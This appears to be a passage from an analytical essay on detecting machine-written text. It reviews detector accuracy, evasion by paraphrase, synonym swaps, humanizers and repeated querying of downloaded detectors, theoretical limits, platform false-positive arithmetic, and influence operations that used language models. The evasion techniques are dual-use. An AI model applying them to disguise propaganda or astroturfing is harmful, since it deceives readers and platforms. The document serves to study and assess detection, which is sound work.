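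The company later applied the same idea to missed machine texts. For a 2025 competition, Emi, Spero and Masrour trained a language model as a classifier on texts from many generators, languages and prompt styles (*Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, 2025). They then found the machine texts on which the classifier made the largest errors, added them and their human counterparts to the training data, and retrained it. According to the *Pangram 3.1* model card (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the company generates its own machine-written training texts.

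Pangram 4 followed in July 2026. The company built it on an unnamed open-weight language model, according to its model card as reported in *Pangram 4*, a review by the software vendor eesel. So one of the best commercial detectors benefited from another developer's decision to release weights. To detect text from GPT or Claude, the company needs recent output from those models but not their weights. Thai reported in *Meet Pangram 3.3* that some text from new OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human, which the update was meant to correct. Pangram has also released two small detectors that run on a laptop, along with their training data and code, for non-commercial use.

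### Detection with only a prompt

Until recently, researchers had little confidence in simply asking a language model whether a text was machine-written. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, show how quickly that has changed. They gave 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, the same prompt and one document at a time, without web search, other tools or sample texts. They asked each model who had written the prose and, separately, who had supplied the ideas, and requested quoted evidence and reasoning.

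All 72 models judged a sample of 860 documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. On ideas, the three models scored 54%, 80% and 97%. Detection accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks of general ability, across the 61 models that had such a score.

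Ten models also judged a larger collection of 36,427 documents, including news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Among 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human-written, Carbon wrongly flagged one, a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and Pangram flagged none. Desai and colleagues caution that these errors are too rare to show which detector is better.

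Bradley Emi, a co-author of the study, works at Pangram Labs, but the finding that a general model can match Pangram hardly helps the company. Pangram was also more expensive at standard rates, costing $376 per thousand documents compared with $27 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as accurate as Fable.

The detectors may have been trained on these public documents. To check, the team tested them on 200 stories that people published or models generated after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the main collection. The team also tested 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and Carbon flagged 0.5% of them. Nobody can verify who wrote those articles, so some of the flags may be correct.

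This is the best evidence yet for the capability claim, but it doesn't show that models detect well because they write well. The stronger models also reason better and have trained on web data containing more machine text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1% of quality-filtered web text from August 2026 is machine-generated, and think exposure to such text probably helps with detection.

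The 2023 finding that larger models were worse detectors need not conflict with this. Mireshghallah and colleagues scored each text with a single number calculated from a model's word probabilities. A prompted model can use many kinds of evidence, such as hedged claims or a moral stated outright at the end of a story. In Desai and colleagues' study, asking GPT-6.1 Sol for explanations raised its accuracy by more than 10 points on one of the harder tasks, which was to judge who had supplied the ideas in machine-written prose.

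The access claim holds up poorly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, yet each company's models can detect text from the others. If detection depended mainly on a model's familiarity with its own habits, as the Grover team proposed, each model should be especially good at detecting its own writing. There is little sign of this. In the test on new stories, both detectors gave higher machine scores to stories by GPT-6.1 Sol than to those by Claude Opus 5.5. That result comes from a footnote and covers only one set of stories, and a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues did find that models recognise their own output. But self-recognition can't explain how Claude detects text from GPT or Gemini.

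The study also tested whether models could name the company behind a machine-written text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even for texts from two models released after it. For eight other companies, several of which release their models' weights, it was right only 20% of the time, and Fable 5.2 was right 35% of the time. The strongest detectors attributed to Claude at least 89% of texts by the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. This fits Anthropic's reports that the Chinese developers of these models had trained on Claude's output. So publishing a generator's weights doesn't by itself make its text easy to trace. An investigator who relied on these answers could correctly identify an article as machine-written but blame the wrong company.

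Open-weight models were also weaker as detectors. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 83% accurate on prose, 11 points behind Fable. Nearly all of that gap came from documents that mixed human and machine work. On stories people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, Kimi was right about the prose 76% of the time and Fable every time. On human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, sometimes changing only about 2% of the words, Kimi scored 62% and Fable 81%. On fully machine-written texts, Kimi scored 95.1% and Fable 96.5%. On fully human ones, Fable scored 100% and Kimi 98.7%, wrongly flagging about three of 229 texts. Another open model, GLM-5.3, did almost as well as Kimi, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the human texts.

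For whole articles like Grover's, then, a defender can get close to the best results with a model that anyone can download. That matters to people who can't send private documents to a company or don't want their defence to depend on its prices and rules. They have a good case for open weights, but any strong open model would meet their needs, so there is no special reason to release the generator that a propagandist is using.

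## Whether detection survives evasion and works in practice

Google's and Pangram's detectors caught 97% of machine-written texts in tests, but nobody had tried to disguise those texts. A propagandist who knows that platforms run detectors has a strong reason to disguise them. The *Grover* team warned on its project page that accuracy might fall in practice, and that misses and false alarms both have serious consequences.

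### Adversaries who adapt

A propagandist may fine-tune a generator on new material to get the right style, even without trying to evade detection. In one OpenAI test, Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and used the original model as the detector. Accuracy fell to 76%. They don't state the starting figure, but it was probably the 83 to 85% that the largest GPT-2 had reached when detecting its own unaltered output.

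In a small test by Middlebury researchers, Grover's detection rate was much lower on extremist text than on ordinary GPT-2 text, and the researchers concluded that real-time detection of fake extremist text was still unrealistic. This may not conflict with Grover's strong results on fake Amazon reviews, because those reviews came from the smallest GPT-2, whose output is easier to detect.

*Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attacker who published only the articles Grover missed gained just a temporary advantage, because accuracy recovered once the detector had trained on more of that attacker's articles. But the defender has to obtain those articles and know that a machine wrote them, which is hard when the detector has just classified them as human-written.

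Editing finished articles gave mixed results. Ji and his fellow students replaced words at random with synonyms, changing up to 50 or 60% of an article, and Grover's classifications stayed the same. But in 2021, Gagiano, Kim and colleagues found in *Robustness Analysis of Grover for Machine-Generated News Detection* that changing a single character could make Grover fail. With unlimited attempts, attacks of this kind succeeded on up to 97% of targeted articles. The results probably differ because a random edit rarely hits a weak spot, while an attacker who can keep querying the detector will eventually find one.

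Knowing how a detection system works can help an attacker avoid it, a cost of releasing detectors that Zellers's argument leaves out. Shevlane and Dafoe list this among their factors as "transferability", and OpenAI acknowledged the same risk when it published its RoBERTa detector. A company can limit how often anyone queries a detector it keeps on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded Grover can test text against it as often as they like.

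### Generators the defender has not seen

*Threat Scenarios and Best Practices for Neural Fake News Detection* (Pagnoni, Garciarena and Tsvetkov, 2022) sorted adversaries by budget. The cheapest option is to use an existing generator, through a website or on rented hardware. An adversary with more money fine-tunes one, and those with the most train a new one. For each case, the researchers looked for the defender's minimax strategy, the choice of detector and training data with the best worst-case outcome.

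| What the adversary does | Estimated cost in 2022 | Worst-case accuracy of the best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a known generator | $0 to $130,000 | 92.8% |
| Fine-tunes a known generator | $100,000 or more | 74.2% |
| Trains a new generator | $100,000 to over $1 million | 64.8% |

The fine-tuned generators wrote news about COVID-19, while the detectors had trained on general web text. The 74.2% is for GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion weights. A detector trained on GPT-Neo's COVID articles scored 96%, so most of the loss came from the lack of such examples in the training data. In the third case, GPT-3 served as a new generator that the defender had never sampled.

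The first figure is favorable to the defender because the detector had trained on text made with the adversary's own sampling rule. Detectors trained on nucleus samples scored 8.6 points lower on average when the generator sampled from its full distribution instead. The costs are also out of date, since a propagandist can now download and fine-tune far better models for much less.

Pagnoni and colleagues also showed that a detector can score well by relying on a formatting quirk in its training data. In one collection, the human-written news had stray spaces before punctuation. A detector trained on it reached 99.9% accuracy, but fell to 60% on texts without those spaces. They recommended that developers release a strong detector with each generator, along with samples of the generator's output and of the human text used to train it.

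Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built classifiers from 30 measurable features of writing, such as vocabulary and readability. On one benchmark, the classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect). Classifiers trained and tested afresh on a second benchmark reached 0.80. Performance fell substantially when the subject matter or the generator changed, and the features that mattered most differed markedly between the two benchmarks. These classifiers are simple, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about Pangram or a prompted frontier model, but it is a reason to distrust any score from a single benchmark.

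### Paraphrase and false alarms

Researchers usually measure evasion by altering machine-written texts and comparing them with untouched human ones. But people also run their writing through grammar checkers and rewriting tools. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, therefore altered both kinds of text in the same ways. They set each of nine detectors to flag 1% of unaltered human texts and left that cutoff in place. The results for four of them were:

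| Detector | Machine texts caught, unaltered (%) | After paraphrase (%) | After synonym changes (%) | Human texts flagged after paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74 | 68 | 30 | 14 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, using GPT-Neo | 69 | 59 | 22 | 20 |
| RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphraser | 24 | 21 | 16 | 3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on ChatGPT's answers | 23 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

The paraphraser was DIPPER, a 2023 language model that helped defeat the detectors of its day. It now does little to hide machine text from Binoculars, but paraphrasing human text with it raises that detector's false-positive rate from 1% to 14%, because DIPPER is also a generator and leaves traces in the text. The usual test misses this problem because it paraphrases only the machine texts. Shill and Nandi found that Binoculars' AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.93 under that test, but fell to 0.81 when they paraphrased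 the human texts as well.

Some of those 14% may not be errors. The person had the ideas and wrote a first version, but a machine chose the final words. A newspaper that bans machine-written prose might want such text flagged, while a student accused of having a chatbot write an essay would call the flag false.

Synonym swaps hurt the two probability tests most, because they replace about a fifth of the words with less likely ones. They hurt the two trained classifiers less, but those had caught few texts to begin with. The choice of generator mattered more than the edits. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but did worse than guessing on freely sampled text from MPT, an older open model.

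Tools built for evasion reduce detection more than an ordinary paraphraser does. Shill and Nandi cite a test in which a commercial "humanizer" cut Binoculars' F1 score from 0.75 to 0.55. They also cite a 2026 study of a paraphraser trained against detectors with reinforcement learning. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detectors caught an average of 0.1% of its texts. Shill and Nandi's own collections date from 2024, and their nine detectors include no commercial product or prompted frontier model, so the best current detectors may resist evasion better.

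### A theoretical limit and its escape

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector, however clever. Let $M$ be the probability distribution of a generator's texts and $H$ that of human texts. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(M,H)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $M$ and $H$ give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector $D$,

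$$\mathrm{AUROC}(D)\le \frac{1}{2}+\mathrm{TV}(M,H)-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(M,H)^2}{2}$$

where AUROC is another name for AUC. If the distance is 0.2, the limit is $0.5+0.2-0.02=0.68$, not far above guessing.

The proof starts from the fact that a detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the distance, because the texts it flags form a set. At a distance of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Averaging the highest possible recall over all false-positive rates gives the formula.

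The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the two distributions are, or that they must converge as generators improve. Companies train chatbots to give helpful answers in a consistent manner rather than to reproduce the whole range of human writing. The theorem also implies that a detector with 97% recall and 0.01% false positives can exist only if the distance between the distributions is at least about 0.97 for the texts in question. The limit therefore hardly constrains detection of undisguised output from current models. It matters more when an adversary trains a model specifically to reduce that distance.

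Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a defender can often examine more than one text from the same source. Unless human and machine texts have identical distributions, the distance between collections of independent texts approaches its maximum of 1 as the collections grow. Suppose 60% of a generator's texts have some trait that only 40% of human texts have, a gap of 0.2. A defender can infer little from one text. But a defender who checks 100 texts from each account, and labels the account a machine when more than half have the trait, will correctly classify about 97% of machine accounts and 98% of human ones.

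A long article also gives a detector more evidence, though its sentences are not independent. Combining evidence from many texts helps a platform watching a prolific account, but it does little for a reader with one article. A careful propagandist can also make detection harder by spreading texts over many accounts or mixing in human writing.

### What the error rates mean for a platform

Most published tests use roughly equal numbers of human and machine texts, but a platform may receive far more of one kind. Suppose a platform scans 10,000 articles, of which machines wrote 100. Suppose also that its detector catches 92% of machine-written articles and wrongly flags 8% of human ones, which is one way to interpret Grover's reported accuracy. It would catch 92 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 792 of the 9,900 human ones. Only about one flag in ten would be correct, so people would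 have to check 884 articles to find the 92.

With 97% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate, the figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, the platform would catch 97 and wrongly flag about one person, so almost every flag would be correct. Almost all of this large improvement comes from the lower false-positive rate.

These better figures assume that machines wrote the 100 articles in full and that nobody altered them to escape detection. They also assume that the human articles resemble the English texts in the test and have not been through a rewriting tool. Even then, the false-positive rate is based on a single error, and the true rate could plausibly be several times higher. If all of Carbon's flags in the test on recent news were mistakes, its false-positive rate would be 0.5%, and the platform would wrongly flag about 50 human articles. At Binoculars' 14% false-positive rate on paraphrased human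 writing, the platform would wrongly flag 1,386.

### Detectors in the field

Independent testing supports the claim that the best commercial detectors have low error rates. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, with an open RoBERTa detector. They proposed that users set a maximum false positive rate and then compare detectors under that cap. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing much recall, and it still performed well on text altered by a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. The open detector did much worse than the commercial ones, so one detector's results don't reliably predict another's.

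In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues used Pangram to scan 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers had published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram classified around 9% as partly or fully machine-written, with higher shares at small local papers and on topics such as the weather. Of 100 flagged articles that the researchers read, only five disclosed the use of AI. A false-positive rate well below 1% could account for only a small part of the 9%, so the overall estimate is sound even if some individual classifications are wrong.

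Propagandists have also used language models much as the Grover team feared. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' stories with a political slant. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The operators left some of their instructions to the model in the published text, which anyone could recognise as evidence of its use without a statistical detector.

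AI companies find such operations mainly through their own customers' activity. In *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025), Anthropic described a business that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for paying clients. The business used Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. Anthropic could see those requests because Claude runs on its servers. OpenAI's threat report of June 2025 describes a Chinese operation that had ChatGPT write social media comments and draft an internal performance review, which was far better evidence of a coordinated campaign than the comments were.

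Social media companies can see how accounts behave, even though they can't see the requests sent to text generators. OpenAI found in 2019 that large platforms' statements about fighting disinformation consistently emphasised signals outside the text, such as shared internet addresses, the timing of posts and the connections between accounts. Solaiman and colleagues expected these signals to remain central however good detectors became, because a perfect generator would leave no trace in the words. The signals also work against propagandists who write their own text, and they matter most when a propagandist runs a downloaded model, since no developer then has a record of the requests.

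### Machine-written and false

A NeurIPS reviewer noticed that the Grover paper first defines its detector's task as telling real news from fake, but later tests whether it can tell human writing from machine writing. The two tasks were closer in 2019 than they are now, because few newspapers used language models, so a fluent news article with traces of a generator would have been suspicious. But Pagnoni and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that most generated text had no malicious purpose and that people still wrote most online disinformation.

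The value of a flag as evidence of falsehood depends on how often honest writers use machines. If a detector flags a share $a$ of false articles and a share $b$ of true ones, a flag multiplies the odds that an article is false by $a/b$. Pangram flagged 9% of articles in American newspapers, so $b$ would be 9% if those newspapers' articles were all true and typical of true articles. Even if machines wrote every false article and the detector caught them all, a flag would then raise the odds only about elevenfold. If one article in 100 were false, about 10% of the flagged articles would be false. If propagandists used machines as often as newspapers do, a flag would not change the odds. A better detector wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that every flag correctly identifies machine writing.

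Machine authorship is better evidence of deception when the author's identity is part of the claim. A thousand comments that appear to come from a thousand citizens are deceptive if one program wrote them all, whatever they say about the policy. Zelikman worried about this kind of astroturfing, which a detector could expose by identifying the comments as machine-written. But such comments are short, and detectors are less accurate on short texts. In Pagnoni and colleagues' tests on the largest GPT-2, accuracy fell from 96% on passages of 256 tokens to 76% on passages of 32. Shill and Nandi found that cutting texts to 50 words reduced Fast-DetectGPT's recall from 72% to 32% at a false-positive rate of about 1%. RADAR wrongly flagged 61% of human texts of that length, so a platform that relied on it to remove fake comments would also remove many from real citizens.
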